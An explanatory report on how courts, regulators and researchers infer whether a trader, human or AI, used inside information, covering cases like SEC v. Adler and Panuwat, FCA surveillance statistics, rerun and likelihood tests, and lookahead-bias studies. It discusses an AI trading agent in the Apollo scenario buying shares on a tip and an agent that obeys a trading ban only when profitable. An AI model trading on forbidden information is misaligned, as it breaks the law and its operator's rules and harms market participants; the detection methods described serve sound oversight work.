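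The government added this defence late. Rodgers (1993), in *Treasury adds defences to insider dealing Bill*, reported that the Treasury was trying to pacify City of London financial firms, which feared their staff would break the law by accident. The defence took effect in March 1994.

Unlike Rule 10b5-1, section 53 does not require a written plan. Nelson's employee, who sells her shares to make a down payment after hearing about a merger, could use the defence, but she would have to prove it in court. The law firm Willkie advises that a regular pattern of dealing or a documented strategy makes the defence easier to prove.

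All such evidence is indirect. The court has the employee's bank letters, her earlier trades and her own testimony, but her testimony is a guess about what she would have done, and she has a strong interest in the answer. Whether she would still have sold on Friday without news of the merger is what lawyers call a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in different circumstances. The court can't answer it directly, because it can't send her back to the start of the week and keep the news from her.

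A Hong Kong case shows that even convincing evidence that information did not change a decision may not settle whether it was used. Conventus Law (2018) describes how two executives of an insolvent listed company sold their shares during a speculative boom and made more than HK$10 million. The executives knew that a creditor had demanded repayment of a large debt, but the public did not. Hong Kong's defence depends on the trader's purpose, and a tribunal accepted that they had sold only because of the boom. The Court of Final Appeal rejected the defence by four votes to one. The majority held that the executives had used the information because they knew the price would have been lower if the market had known it too. The dissenting judge would have excused anyone who would have made the same sale without the information, as in Britain.

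The executives probably would have sold even if they hadn't known about the debt. The majority points out that they also knew they were getting more than the shares were worth, and that the buyers did not know this. This is a real problem for O'Scannlain's argument about disadvantage, but it comes close to restoring the possession rule, because almost anyone who sells while holding bad news knows that the price is too high.

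### Rerunning the decision

An operator can restore the text as it stood before the agent chose its order, delete Sally's email and let the model decide again, which no court can do with the employee.

The removal test, which machine learning researchers also call an ablation, consists of doing this many times:

1. Choose the decision and the outcome to count, such as any purchase of LING.
2. Run the model *n* times on the original context and record the share of runs that end in a purchase, *p*₁.
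3. Remove the forbidden item, change nothing else, run the model another *n* times and record the share *p*₀.
4. Calculate the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀.

The operator must test the agent with the same model version, temperature and other sampling settings it had when it traded, because changing any of these would mean testing a different agent.

The operator also has to remove every trace of the item. In the Apollo scenario, deleting only Sally's email would leave news of the merger in the agent's earlier reasoning. In a long run with many tool calls, finding everything the item affected is itself difficult.

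Suppose the agent buys LING in 34 of 40 runs with the tip and in 6 of 40 without it. The rates are 0.85 and 0.15, and the difference is 0.70. Another 80 runs would give slightly different numbers, so the operator should also report a margin of error. The usual approximate 95% interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* ]

Here the square root is about 0.080, and 1.96 times that is about 0.16, so the interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.86. If the operator repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The result is strong evidence that the tip makes the agent much more likely to buy in this context, but not that it caused any particular purchase.

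### The number of runs

One run with the tip and one without it prove very little about whether the tip changed the decision. If the tip made no difference and the agent bought half the time, it would still buy in the run with the tip and hold in the run without it one time in four. A single pair of runs can also miss a real effect. With the rates in the example, where the tip has a very large effect, a pair would fail to show a purchase with the tip and none without it about 28% of the time.

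Detecting small effects takes far more runs. The table gives standard approximations of the number of runs needed for an agent that buys 15% of the time without the tip. With that many runs, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the effect four times out of five.

| Purchase rate with the tip | Difference | Runs needed with the tip, and again without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | about 25 |
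| 25% | 0.10 | about 250 |
| 20% | 0.05 | about 900 |
| 16% | 0.01 | about 21,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. If an agent makes a million decisions a year, even an effect of one percentage point means that about 10,000 of them would come out differently because of information it was forbidden to use.

A test with few runs can therefore make a firm look innocent. If the agent bought in 20 of 40 runs with the tip and in 20 of 40 without it, the observed difference would be zero, but the interval would run from about −22 to 22 percentage points. The tip could still be raising the purchase rate by 20 points, so the firm could not report this result as proof that its agent ignored the tip.

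The burden of proof makes a large difference here. Prosecutors under *Smith* would want an interval entirely above zero. A defendant relying on the British defence would want one with both ends close to zero, which usually takes many more runs. When the interval is wide, neither side can prove much, so the side with the burden loses.

The size of the difference matters too, because courts have not agreed on how large a part the information must play. In one criminal case that Horwich cites, *United States v. Rajaratnam*, the jury instruction required only that the information be "a factor, however small". Any difference reliably above zero would fit that wording. O'Scannlain's "significant factor" suggests a higher threshold, though nobody has put a number on it. The British defence depends mainly on how often the agent buys without the tip. It is plausible that the agent would have done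 the same anyway if it buys in 95% of those runs, but not if it buys in 15%.

### Comparing probabilities

Counting purchases ignores the probabilities the model computes for each token. An investigator who can see these probabilities can compare how likely the agent's actual output was with and without the forbidden information, as Siddiqui and colleagues did using perplexity.

Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, uses the logarithm of the same quantity. For a context *C* and a fixed output *T* made up of *m* tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

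ℓ(*C*, *T*) = −(1/*m*) Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *C*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

A higher value means that the model found the output more surprising. If *C*′ is the altered context, the influence of the item is

Δ = ℓ(*C*′, *T*) − ℓ(*C*, *T*)

A positive Δ means that the original item made the output more likely. If removing Sally's email lowers the average probability of the order's tokens from 0.5 to 0.4, as in the perplexity example, Δ is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the average falls to 0.05, Δ is about 2.3 nats.

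This method needs two passes over the text, one with the item and one without it, and it can detect shifts too small to show in a few dozen runs. It has a drawback for agents that reason before they act. If *T* includes the agent's reasoning, removing the email will make a sentence that mentions the merger much less likely, even if the purchase did not depend on the email. If the investigator scores only the order and leaves the reasoning in the context, the reasoning may still contain the tip. The calculation also covers only one of the many lines of reasoning that could have led the agent to the same order, so the investigator still has to run the agent repeatedly to measure the effect on the decision as a whole.

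### Lorup's test of private notes

Lorup used the method on a problem very similar to that of forbidden information. A language model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, acted as both a proposer, which wrote private notes and then a public statement, and a verifier, which checked the statement. The verifier could read the private notes in one version of the model, while a mask kept it from reading them directly in the other. Lorup wanted a test that could tell the two versions apart.

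Simple text comparisons failed. When Lorup looked for four-token sequences that appeared in both the private notes and the verifier's text, 84% of cases in the masked version appeared to show leakage. Most of this overlap was innocent, because both roles were working on the same problem and wrote the same equations. After Lorup excluded phrases that also appeared in the problem or the public statements, the rates were 64% for the open version and 54% for the masked one, a small difference.

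Next, Lorup planted random strings and absurd claims in the private notes and checked whether the verifier repeated them. It never did, in either version. Lorup's explanation is that models trained to follow instructions often ignore irrelevant nonsense even when they can read it. A compliance officer who searched a trading agent's orders for words from Sally's email could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the agent hadn't relied on it, because an order contains only a ticker, a side and a number of shares.

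The likelihood test did separate the versions. Lorup replaced the proposer's private notes with notes from a different problem, kept the public statement and the verifier's text the same, and calculated Δ:

| Test | Verifier can read the private notes | Mask blocks the private notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared phrases, after correction | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Planted strings repeated | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Likelihood test | 54.4% | 13.6% |

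The last row gives the share of tests in which Lorup counted an influence, meaning a positive Δ. This share is somewhat hard to interpret, because a swap that moved the likelihood up or down at random would also give a positive Δ about half the time. The average shift is better evidence. On average, the original notes made each token of the verifier's text about 7% more likely in the open version (0.068 nats per token) and about 2% more likely in the masked one (0.022 nats per token).

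Lorup also found a flaw in the first version of the test. The replacement notes often differed in length from the originals, which shifted all the later text. This model's output depends on the position of the text, so the likelihood could change even if the verifier had no access to the content. Lorup fixed this by using replacements with the same number of tokens. For the same reason, a careful removal test on the trading agent might replace Sally's email with an equally long message about the office car park instead of deleting it.

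Even with equal lengths, some influence remained in the masked version. Lorup repeated the test on three versions of the model saved during training, making 13,734 comparisons and counting only shifts above 0.05 nats per token. The proposer's notes influenced the verifier in 23.6% to 39.3% of comparisons, depending on the version, and there was influence in the reverse direction in 2.3% to 7.0%.

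The influence travelled through the public statement, although its words had not changed. When a model processes a word, it computes an internal state that also reflects the earlier text. The states for the public statement therefore carried traces of the private notes, and the verifier had access to those states. When Lorup blocked the path from the notes to those states, Δ became exactly zero in every comparison. Lorup acknowledges that this is partly true by construction, because no other path was left. Even so, anyone who reruns an agent's decision with altered text should have the model process that text again from the point of the change, because internal states saved from the original run could carry traces of the deleted item.

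The study is good evidence that searching for copied words can miss real influence that a likelihood test can find. It is weaker evidence about trading agents, because all the versions came from training one small model, and Lorup measured changes in the likelihood of a text, not whether the verifier would have reached a different verdict.

### Dependence without an explanation

Both forms of the test measure how much an output depends on part of the input, but not how the dependence arises. Sally's email is evidence that LING's price will rise, but it also mentions LING by name when the agent is looking for something to buy. Perhaps any message about LING would have the same effect. An investigator could check this by substituting an email of the same length that mentions the company but no merger. The investigator could also test whether the agent responds to the content by changing the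 news, for example by having Sally report that a merger has collapsed.

The difference can also be negative. Suppose the agent would have bought LING in most runs, but stops doing so after reading in the email that it must not trade on the merger. Its decision then depends causally on the information, but the agent has done what the duty to abstain requires. An investigator has to look at the direction of the effect and at what the agent did before calling the decision a violation.

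Information that reinforces a choice is harder to deal with. Suppose the market tool recommends LING strongly on the second day, and the agent buys in 39 of 40 runs without the tip and in all 40 with it. The removal test would show almost no effect, however much weight the agent gave the tip. Under the British defence that is arguably the right result, because the agent would have done the same anyway. It is less clearly right under *Smith*, because a jury could decide that the tip was a significant factor for a trader who already had another good reason to buy.

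The same thing happens when two forbidden items support the same decision. If a second colleague also wrote about the merger, deleting either email alone might not change the decision, because the other would be enough. The investigator would have to know about both emails and remove them together.

The investigator can detect some of this hidden influence by recording more than whether the agent bought. An agent that buys LING in every run may still order 1,000 shares without the tip and 10,000 with it, which is the kind of change that worried Altimari. The investigator can also remove the public recommendation from both sets of runs. If the agent then buys with the tip and holds without it, the tip is enough on its own to make the agent buy. But this doesn't show that the tip influenced the original decision, because the recommendation was present then and the agent may have acted on it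 alone.

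## How regulators infer use from timing and records

To prove use, regulators reconstruct a trader's decision from phone records, emails and trades. Many courts infer use from possession of the information but let the trader rebut that inference. Under this approach, Sally's email would count as evidence against the trading agent's firm. The firm could rebut it with, for example, a log showing that the agent chose the order before the email arrived.

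### The phone calls in SEC v. Adler

The best-known American version of this position comes from Judge Anderson (1998), in *SEC v. Adler*, an Eleventh Circuit decision about shares in Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer. Richard Adler was one of the company's outside directors. On Sunday, November 15, 1992, he joined a special board meeting by telephone from Taiwan and learned that three senior executives had allegedly made $4 million in false accounting entries. Harvey Pegram, a founder of Comptronix who no longer worked there, had known Adler for more than thirty years. The records for Monday show the following:

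- At 7:53 a.m., Pegram called Adler's home in Taiwan. The call lasted 72 seconds.
- At 7:55, Pegram called his wife, Margie.
- At about 8:07, she called their stockbroker and ordered the sale of 50,000 Comptronix shares at $21 or better.
- At 8:02 p.m., Pegram called Philip Choy, a business associate in Hong Kong.
- At 9:39 p.m., Choy faxed his company's broker an order to sell 5,000 Comptronix shares.

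The Pegrams sold another 100,000 shares by November 24. On November 25, Comptronix announced that it was investigating its accounts, and its share price fell 72%, from $22 to about $6. The SEC said Adler had tipped off Pegram and that the couple had avoided losses of about $2.3 million.

The Pegrams had an innocent explanation for almost everything. They testified that they had decided that summer to sell 150,000 of their 400,000 shares because their broker had advised them to diversify, and that in August their tax planner had told them to sell in the fourth quarter. They said they had planned to sell after the presidential election on November 3, but Mrs. Pegram's father fell ill and died. She returned from his funeral on Friday, November 13, and said that Monday was her first chance to call the broker. The couple had also sold 60,000 shares in 1990 and 380,000 in 1991. Pegram said that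 he had phoned Adler to ask about prices for electronic parts and had phoned his wife to wake her up.

The directors still owned about 250,000 shares when the news came out, which lost about $4 million in value that day. This is probably their best point, because anyone who knew about the fraud had a good reason to sell everything. But selling everything would have looked much more suspicious, and on November 16 the directors did not yet know that the false entries totaled $16 million.

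A jury heard the case for seven days and could not reach a verdict. The trial judge then ruled for the defendants, reasoning that the Pegrams' plan rebutted any inference from the timing. The Eleventh Circuit found that a reasonable jury could have believed either side, so it reversed the ruling and sent the case back without deciding whether Pegram had used a tip.

### Who has to prove what

In the 1992 case, the SEC had no recording of the 72-second call, so a jury would have to infer from the timing that Adler had told Pegram about the fraud, and then infer that Pegram had sold because of it. With an AI agent, a complete log normally shows what the agent had in its context, so only its use of the information has to be inferred.

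One of Pegram's earlier sales raised only that second issue. In September 1989, when he was still a director, he attended a board meeting where directors heard that the company might lose its largest customer. Within two weeks he had sold 20,000 shares, about 2% of his holding. He said he had been planning the sale to buy an eighteen-wheel truck for his son's business. His broker confirmed that they had discussed it before the meeting, the company's lawyer had approved it, and an agreement that kept directors from selling had just expired.

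The SEC argued that none of this mattered, because Pegram had the information when he sold. Anderson rejected that argument, but he wrote that when an insider trades while possessing material nonpublic information, "a strong inference arises that such information was used". The insider can offer evidence to the contrary, and the jury then weighs all the evidence. Anderson did not think Pegram's evidence was enough to end the case without a trial, because a jury could still find that the board meeting had hastened the sale or changed the price Pegram would accept.

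Under this test the SEC still has to persuade the jury that the trader more likely than not used the information. Proof of possession is enough to get the case to a jury, and a trader who offers nothing in reply will probably lose. But if the jury finds the SEC's account and the trader's equally likely, the SEC loses. Anderson noted that the SEC could adopt a rule requiring the trader to persuade the jury instead, as the British defence does. Two years later the SEC adopted its awareness rule instead.

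Anderson's main reason for the inference was that motives are hard to prove and the trader knows them better than anyone else. The SEC seems to have recognised that a possession rule can catch innocent traders. Anderson cites a 1983 speech in which the SEC's general counsel defended the possession test but said the agency would be "cautious" about suing traders with a plausible explanation.

### Earlier and later versions of the presumption

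The SEC had used much the same test in *Investors Management* (1971), a case against investment firms that sold shares in Douglas Aircraft after a tip about its earnings. The firms replied that they had acted on an unconfirmed rumour and careful analysis, but the SEC did not find this sufficient. One commissioner added that he would excuse a firm that had clearly made a definite decision to trade before it received the information, provided the information played no substantial role.

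In *SEC v. Lipson* (2002), the Seventh Circuit upheld a verdict against the chief executive of the hair salon chain Supercuts, who had sold shares before the company reported poor results. The court accepted that a jury could infer use of inside information from possession of it.

EU law in 2009 prohibited insiders from "using" inside information. In *Spector Photo Group*, decided that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law presumes an insider who has such information and trades in the shares concerned has used it, though the insider must have a chance to rebut the presumption. Spector, a listed Belgian company, had bought its own shares for an employee option scheme shortly before it published news that raised the price. The Belgian regulator fined the company and one of its managers.

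The Court also said that judges should consider the purpose of the ban, which is to protect the integrity of the market and investors' confidence in it. For example, a company that buys shares in a takeover target while knowing about its own planned bid does not necessarily break the law. In *Adler*, Pegram had to argue that the information did not cause his sale, but under *Spector* a European trader can also argue that the trade did not exploit an unfair advantage.

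### Seven minutes in SEC v. Panuwat

Matthew Panuwat acted even faster than the Pegrams. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) gives the times. At 12:19 p.m. on August 18, 2016, the chief executive of Medivation, the drug company where Panuwat worked, emailed him and twelve colleagues. He wrote that Pfizer wanted to agree on a takeover that weekend, and named a price. At 12:26, Panuwat began buying call options on Incyte, another drug company, which would pay off if Incyte's share price rose. By 12:59 he had spent $116,905.

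Pfizer's takeover became public the following Monday, and Incyte's shares rose 7.7% that day. The SEC put Panuwat's profit at $107,066.

Judge Orrick refused to dismiss the case before trial. He called the seven-minute gap the SEC's strongest evidence and held that a jury could infer from it that Panuwat had used the email. The jury found him liable in April 2024. According to Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Court to Weigh Competing Post-Trial Motions*, Panuwat objected that the SEC had invited the jury to assume that the first event caused the second merely because it came earlier.

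He did have public reasons to buy. He had followed Incyte for months and praised its data to a banker, and analysts had already written that interest in Medivation made Incyte look attractive. But these reasons had existed since the spring, so they do not explain why he started buying at 12:26 that afternoon.

Orrick upheld the verdict. According to *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024), he ruled that the jury could infer intent from three facts: Panuwat had the information, traded when he did, and told nobody. Orrick fined him three times his profit and permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

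The judges appeared divided over Medivation's trading policy at the appeal hearing on June 11, 2026, Bloomberg Law reports. Judge VanDyke thought the policy clearly favoured Panuwat, according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). Judge Nguyen suggested that a mistake in the jury instructions might not matter if there was evidence that the two companies competed. Akin Gump expects Panuwat to win a new trial at most. The court had not ruled by mid-June and does not appear to have ruled since.

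### How much the timing proves

Suspicious timing is strong evidence only if the same timing would be unlikely without a tip. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

LR = P(timing | Pegram sold because of a tip) / P(timing | Pegram sold for other reasons)

The odds of a tip after considering the timing equal the odds before considering it, multiplied by this ratio. The court record contains no statistics for calculating the ratio, so all the numbers in this example are assumptions.

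The order came within 15 minutes of the call to Adler. If Pegram was acting on a tip, the chance of such a quick order might be 0.5, since he could also have waited. If he was not, we can assume that the couple would have sold at some point in the fourth quarter, as their tax planner advised, and that every moment was equally likely. A quarter has about 64 trading days. If the broker takes orders for eight hours a day, the quarter has about 2,000 15-minute periods, so the chance of an order in this one is about 0.0005. The ratio of the two chances is 0.5/0.0005, or 1,000.

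The funeral greatly increases the second probability. If Mrs. Pegram was waiting for the first working day after her return, an order early on that Monday is not surprising. Suppose the chance of an order in that quarter-hour was then 0.1. The ratio falls to 0.5/0.1, or 5.

A jury may not be sure that the couple were really waiting for that Monday. Let *q* be the probability that they were, assuming that they had no tip. The probability of the timing without a tip is then

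0.1*q* + 0.0005(1 − *q*)

The table shows the results if the jury starts with odds of 1 to 10 that Pegram sold because of a tip.

| Probability that the couple were waiting for that Monday (*q*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Pegram sold because of a tip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 99% |
| 10% | about 48 | 83% |
| 50% | about 10 | 50% |
| 100% | 5 | 33% |

Even an explanation that the jury thinks unlikely takes away most of the timing's value as evidence. Courts therefore have good reason to ask for evidence of a plan that predates the information, such as the tax planner's calculations, because a trader can easily invent a plan afterwards. In the 50% row, the two accounts are equally likely, so the SEC would lose under *Adler*. If Pegram had to persuade the jury instead, he would lose on the same evidence.

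Choy's sale could decide a close case. Anderson noted that the Pegrams' plan does not explain why Choy sold less than two hours after Pegram called him. If that sequence was four times as likely with a tip as without one, and the two coincidences were otherwise independent, even odds would become 4 to 1. Choy had his own explanation, because he had asked his broker about selling in September. But he did not sell in October, when the broker told him the stock had reached a new high.

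The calculation assumes that either the tip caused the sale or there was no tip. Pegram could also have received a tip and then sold as he had already planned. The timing would then look the same as if Adler had told him nothing, so phone records alone could not show that the tip made no difference.

### Evidence beyond the timing

Investigators rarely rely on timing alone. They also compare the trade with the trader's habits, look at what the trader bought, trace communications and check whether the trader's explanation stays the same. The two cases show how this evidence can point in different directions:

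| Evidence | Comptronix, 1992 | Panuwat, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from exposure to trade | about 14 minutes after the call to Adler | 7 minutes after the email |
| Size | 150,000 shares, fewer than the Pegrams sold in 1991 | 70% to 84% of the day's trading in each option he bought |
| Choice of instrument | ordinary shares | short-term options, which he had bought only twice before |
| Communications | short phone calls, contents disputed | an email that named the buyer and the price |
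| Explanation | a plan that a broker and a tax planner supported | no memory of his reasons at first, a detailed account later |

The choice of instrument matters because some investments make sense mainly for people who expect news soon. On November 24, 1992, another of Pegram's associates, Domer Ishler, bought options that would become worthless within three weeks unless Comptronix shares, then trading at $22.50, fell below $20. He had spoken to Pegram for 25 minutes late the night before. He paid about $21,000 for the options and made about $369,000 after the announcement the next day. Ishler replied that he often made risky bets, and his broker agreed. Anderson found this clearly insufficient to rebut the inference, since a taste for risk does not explain why he chose that company on that day.

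An inconsistent explanation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Panuwat first testified that he had no memory of his reasons, then later gave a specific account of why Incyte was undervalued, and Orrick thought this change tended to discredit him. But people forget their reasons and later reconstruct them, and an innocent trader facing a lawsuit has a motive to look for a good explanation.

Some of this evidence is less useful for AI agents. An agent often acts within seconds or minutes of receiving everything in its context, so a short gap between a tip and a trade is weak evidence that the agent used the tip. In the Apollo scenario, the order for LING also comes soon after the manager's demand for profits and the forecast of a downturn. A new agent may have no trading habits to compare with the order. The order's size and the choice of instrument remain useful evidence, especially if the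 operator has records of similar decisions that the agent made without a tip.

### Surveillance at the SEC and FINRA

Until about 2010, an investigation typically began with a price jump after an announcement, and officials then looked for people who had traded just before it. The SEC now also starts from the traders. Its Analysis and Detection Center, formed in 2010, searches billions of trading records going back 15 years for people who repeatedly made well-timed trades before corporate news (Fortune, 2016). The center helped catch Gary Pusey, a plumber who pleaded guilty to insider trading in 2016.

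In July 2022, the SEC charged nine people over three alleged schemes that together made more than $6.8 million (SEC, 2022). All three cases began with the center's data analysis. The defendants included an investment banker, a company's former head of information security and a former FBI trainee, all of whom had allegedly passed information to friends.

A larger case followed on May 6, 2026, when the SEC charged 21 people over an alleged ten-year scheme that used confidential information from several global law firms. Freshfields' *From Patterns to Proof* (2026) presents the case as a change in method, with the SEC now using data analytics and pattern recognition to build cases in which it must prove intent. Insider trading made up about 22% of the SEC's enforcement actions in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement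 Trajectory* (2026). No third quarter in the previous five years had a higher share.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reviews trading that took place before mergers and other major announcements. Its staff ask the company when the deal took shape and who knew about it, and they collect from brokers the names of people who traded. They then send those names to the insiders and ask whether they recognise any. Like the phone records in *Adler*, this helps establish possession, because a well-timed trade is much stronger evidence that the trader had inside information if the trader's brother-in-law worked on the deal.

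A search for patterns among millions of traders will also find some who were just lucky. If a million people each guessed the direction of ten announcements by tossing a coin, about a thousand would be right all ten times. A pattern is a good reason to investigate, but investigators still need evidence that the trader had the information.

### How the FCA measures market cleanliness

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also measures possible insider trading across the whole market. Its market cleanliness statistic is the share of takeover announcements that follow an unusual rise in the target's share price. Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues (2024), in *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology*, explain the current calculation. It starts from the abnormal return, which is the actual return *r* in a short interval *t* minus the expected return:

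ABR*ₜ* = *r*ₜ − E(*r*ₜ)

The FCA then proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the target's share price at five-minute intervals for the 70 days before the announcement. The first 60 of those days serve as a baseline.
2. It adds up the abnormal returns over the 48 hours before the announcement.
3. It compares this total with the totals for other 48-hour periods in the baseline. A percentile score of 95 means that the price rose more than in 95% of them.
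4. It calculates the same kind of score for 500 randomly chosen shares from the FTSE All-Share index over the same 48 hours.
5. It ranks the target's score among theirs and flags the announcement if the target comes in the top 10%.

The comparison with other shares keeps a general market rise from looking like a leak. Under the old method, which used only the target's own history, the FCA would have flagged five announcements in 2022 that the comparison cleared. The targets' prices had risen unusually fast, but so had many other companies'. The old method also stopped at the previous day's closing price, although 35% of announcements in 2023 came during trading hours.

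The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* reports a statistic of 41.1% for 2025, against a five-year average of 33.74%. Because the threshold is the top 10%, about one announcement in ten would be flagged by chance even if nothing leaked. If that rate applies to all the takeovers without a real cause for the rise, about 35% of all takeovers had some cause other than chance. Insider trading is one possible cause, but the FCA points out that journalists and analysts sometimes guess the next target correctly, so neither percentage measures how often insiders traded.

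Two further FCA measures are based on trading itself. In 2025 the FCA found abnormal increases in volume before 154 of 1,898 potentially price-sensitive announcements, or 8.1%. It also looks for participants who do not usually trade the instrument, trade much more in the direction of the news and make a significant profit. These features are similar to those that counted against Panuwat. In the latest figures, trading with these features made up 5.5% of trading before price-moving news, up from 4.1% a year earlier.

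Market-wide figures like these can show whether leaks are becoming more common, but not whether a particular person used inside information. They can also miss cases where an insider trades too little to move the price or trades more than two days before the announcement. An insider may also buy options on a different company's shares, as Panuwat did, and a search for unusual trades in the takeover target would not find those purchases.

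### Decisions not to trade

Trade records are least useful when inside information leads someone not to trade, which lawyers call insider abstention. If an executive meant to sell shares but keeps them because she has learned of a takeover bid, there is no trade for the SEC or the FCA to find.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, cancelling or changing an existing order because of inside information counts as insider dealing. A cancelled order usually leaves a record, but an executive's intention to sell does not if the executive never passed it on to a broker.

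Banning abstention altogether would be close to impossible, because an insider who knows about the bid is not supposed to sell either, so the lawful choice is to keep the shares, which is also profitable. Jesse Fried, a law professor, argued in *Insider Abstention* (2003) that the advantage of abstaining is smaller than it looks if insiders obey the ban on trading. An executive who plans to sell and then hears good news gains by waiting. If she hears bad news instead, the ban stops her planned sale and she loses money. Over many occasions, the gains and losses tend to offset each other.

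This argument fails for a trader who obeys the ban only when doing so is profitable. An operator can test an AI agent for this by running the same planned sale of LING with two versions of Sally's email, one reporting a merger and one reporting that a merger has collapsed. An agent that obeys the ban will hold the shares in both cases. An agent that holds after the good news and sells after the bad news is probably using the information, even in the runs where it doesn't trade.

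## Inferring use from an AI system's track record

An operator can swap one version of Sally's email for another, but nobody can swap out something a model memorised in training. This problem often comes up in backtests, in which researchers ask a model to forecast past stock returns and compare the forecasts with what happened. The model is allowed to use the news of the day but not later articles about how the market reacted, which it may have read in training. Economists call the error from using later information lookahead bias. Like the regulators, researchers have to detect it from indirect evidence, in this case patterns across many forecasts.

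### Training a model without the information

The closest thing to a removal test is to train another model on older text. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, each with a different cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They had two of the models classify each of 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. One was the model whose training text ended the year before the headline, and the other was the 2024 model, whose training text could have covered the outcome. When the difference between the two answers was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was 26.4 basis points higher on average.

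This is good evidence that the 2024 model used information memorized in training. The models also differ in the rest of their training text, but they scored about equally well on general tests, so a difference in ability probably does not explain the result. However, each model has only 1.3 billion parameters, and Yan and colleagues point out that the method cannot be applied to a model already trained on later text.

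### The test of Gao, Jiang and Yan

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, which they revised in June 2026, test a finished model instead. They used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023, and 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. The test has six steps:

1. Show the model a headline and ask whether it is good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. Record the forecast *F* as 1, −1 or 0.
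2. In a separate query, give the model only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the next trading day. Ask whether the price went up or down, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
3. Add the probabilities the model gives to "up" and "down". The sum is the recall score *L*, which runs from 0 to 1.
4. Check that the direction the model recalls matches actual returns when *L* is high.
5. Estimate whether the forecasts predict returns better when *L* is high.
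6. Repeat the test on dates after the training cutoff.

Querying the model without a headline tests whether it already has the forbidden information. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares traded up about 318% the next day. When Gao and colleagues gave the model only Kodak's name, ticker and the date July 29, it assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

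A high recall score could also come from confident guessing, so they compared the recalled direction with real returns. The recalled direction predicted the next day's return in the half of cases with higher scores, but had no detectable relation to returns in the other half.

However, Kodak is a poor example of use, because the headline in the forecasting query reported that the shares had already tripled. The model called the news good, but someone who didn't know what happened next could easily have given the same answer.

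To look for use, Gao and colleagues estimated this regression:

*r* = α + λ + φ*F* + η*L* + δ(*F* × *L*) + *u*

Here *r* is the next day's return in percent. The terms α and λ adjust for differences between companies and between days, and *u* is what the other terms leave unexplained. A forecast that is one step more positive goes with a return that is φ + δ*L* percentage points higher. A positive δ means the forecasts work better when the model recalls the outcome, and a δ of zero means recall makes no difference. A positive δ is therefore reason to suspect that the model used what it recalled, just as a regulator would suspect an analyst whose forecasts were best for companies where she had friends on the board.

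The estimates were 0.141 for φ and 0.162 for δ, so a one-step better forecast went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was 0 and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. The standard deviation of the recall score was 0.415, so a one-standard-deviation increase added 0.162 × 0.415, or about 0.067 percentage points, to the forecast's effect. That is about 32% of the forecast's effect in a simpler regression without the recall score.

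Gao and colleagues also had the model read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and forecast capital spending two quarters ahead. Each *t*-statistic in the table is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 usually count as statistically significant.

| | Headlines and next-day returns | Earnings calls and capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
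| Effect of the forecast alone | 0.209 points | 0.547 points |
| Added effect per standard deviation of recall | 0.067 points (32%) | 0.065 points (12%) |
| *t*-statistic of δ before the cutoff | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| *t*-statistic of δ after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

After the cutoff, the recall scores fell almost to zero. None of the 7,806 queries about share prices in 2024 produced a score above 0.0001. The forecasts still predicted returns, but Gao and colleagues no longer found a significant link between recall and accuracy.

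The fall in recall scores is strong evidence that the query measures memory. The insignificant δ after the cutoff is much weaker evidence, because a regression can hardly estimate the effect of a score that barely varies. In the capital spending test, tiny differences in recalled direction still predicted spending after the cutoff (*t* = 2.98), although the model could not have memorised the outcomes. One likely reason is that this regression adjusted for differences between industries but not between companies, so the scores may have reflected lasting features of the companies.

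### The assumptions behind the test

The test rests on a simple model of how memory gets into a forecast:

*F* = μ + γ*L*ε

In this equation, μ is the return one could expect from the headline, and ε is the surprise, the part of the return that nobody could have predicted from it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, describes how strongly the model applies what it remembers. If γ is zero, the model may remember every outcome without using any of them. Gao and colleagues show that a positive δ indicates a positive γ under certain assumptions:

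- The recall score is unrelated to μ and to the surprise.
- Surprises average zero and are equally large whether or not the model recalls the day.
- The model does not apply its memory perfectly, so γ is below 1.
- The return that goes with a given forecast does not shrink as the recall score rises.

The assumption about the size of surprises is doubtful, because dramatic days get more press coverage and are easier to memorise. The average recall score for share prices peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when markets were unusually volatile. The forecasts take only three values, so a "good" forecast may go with a larger return when prices are moving more. That could make δ positive even if the model used no memories.

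Gao and colleagues suggest that the test on later dates helps rule out such explanations, but it helps little when the recall scores hardly vary. A better check would be to give each company its average recall score from before the cutoff and see whether forecasts for 2024 are still more accurate for companies with higher scores. Researchers could also divide each return by the stock's usual volatility.

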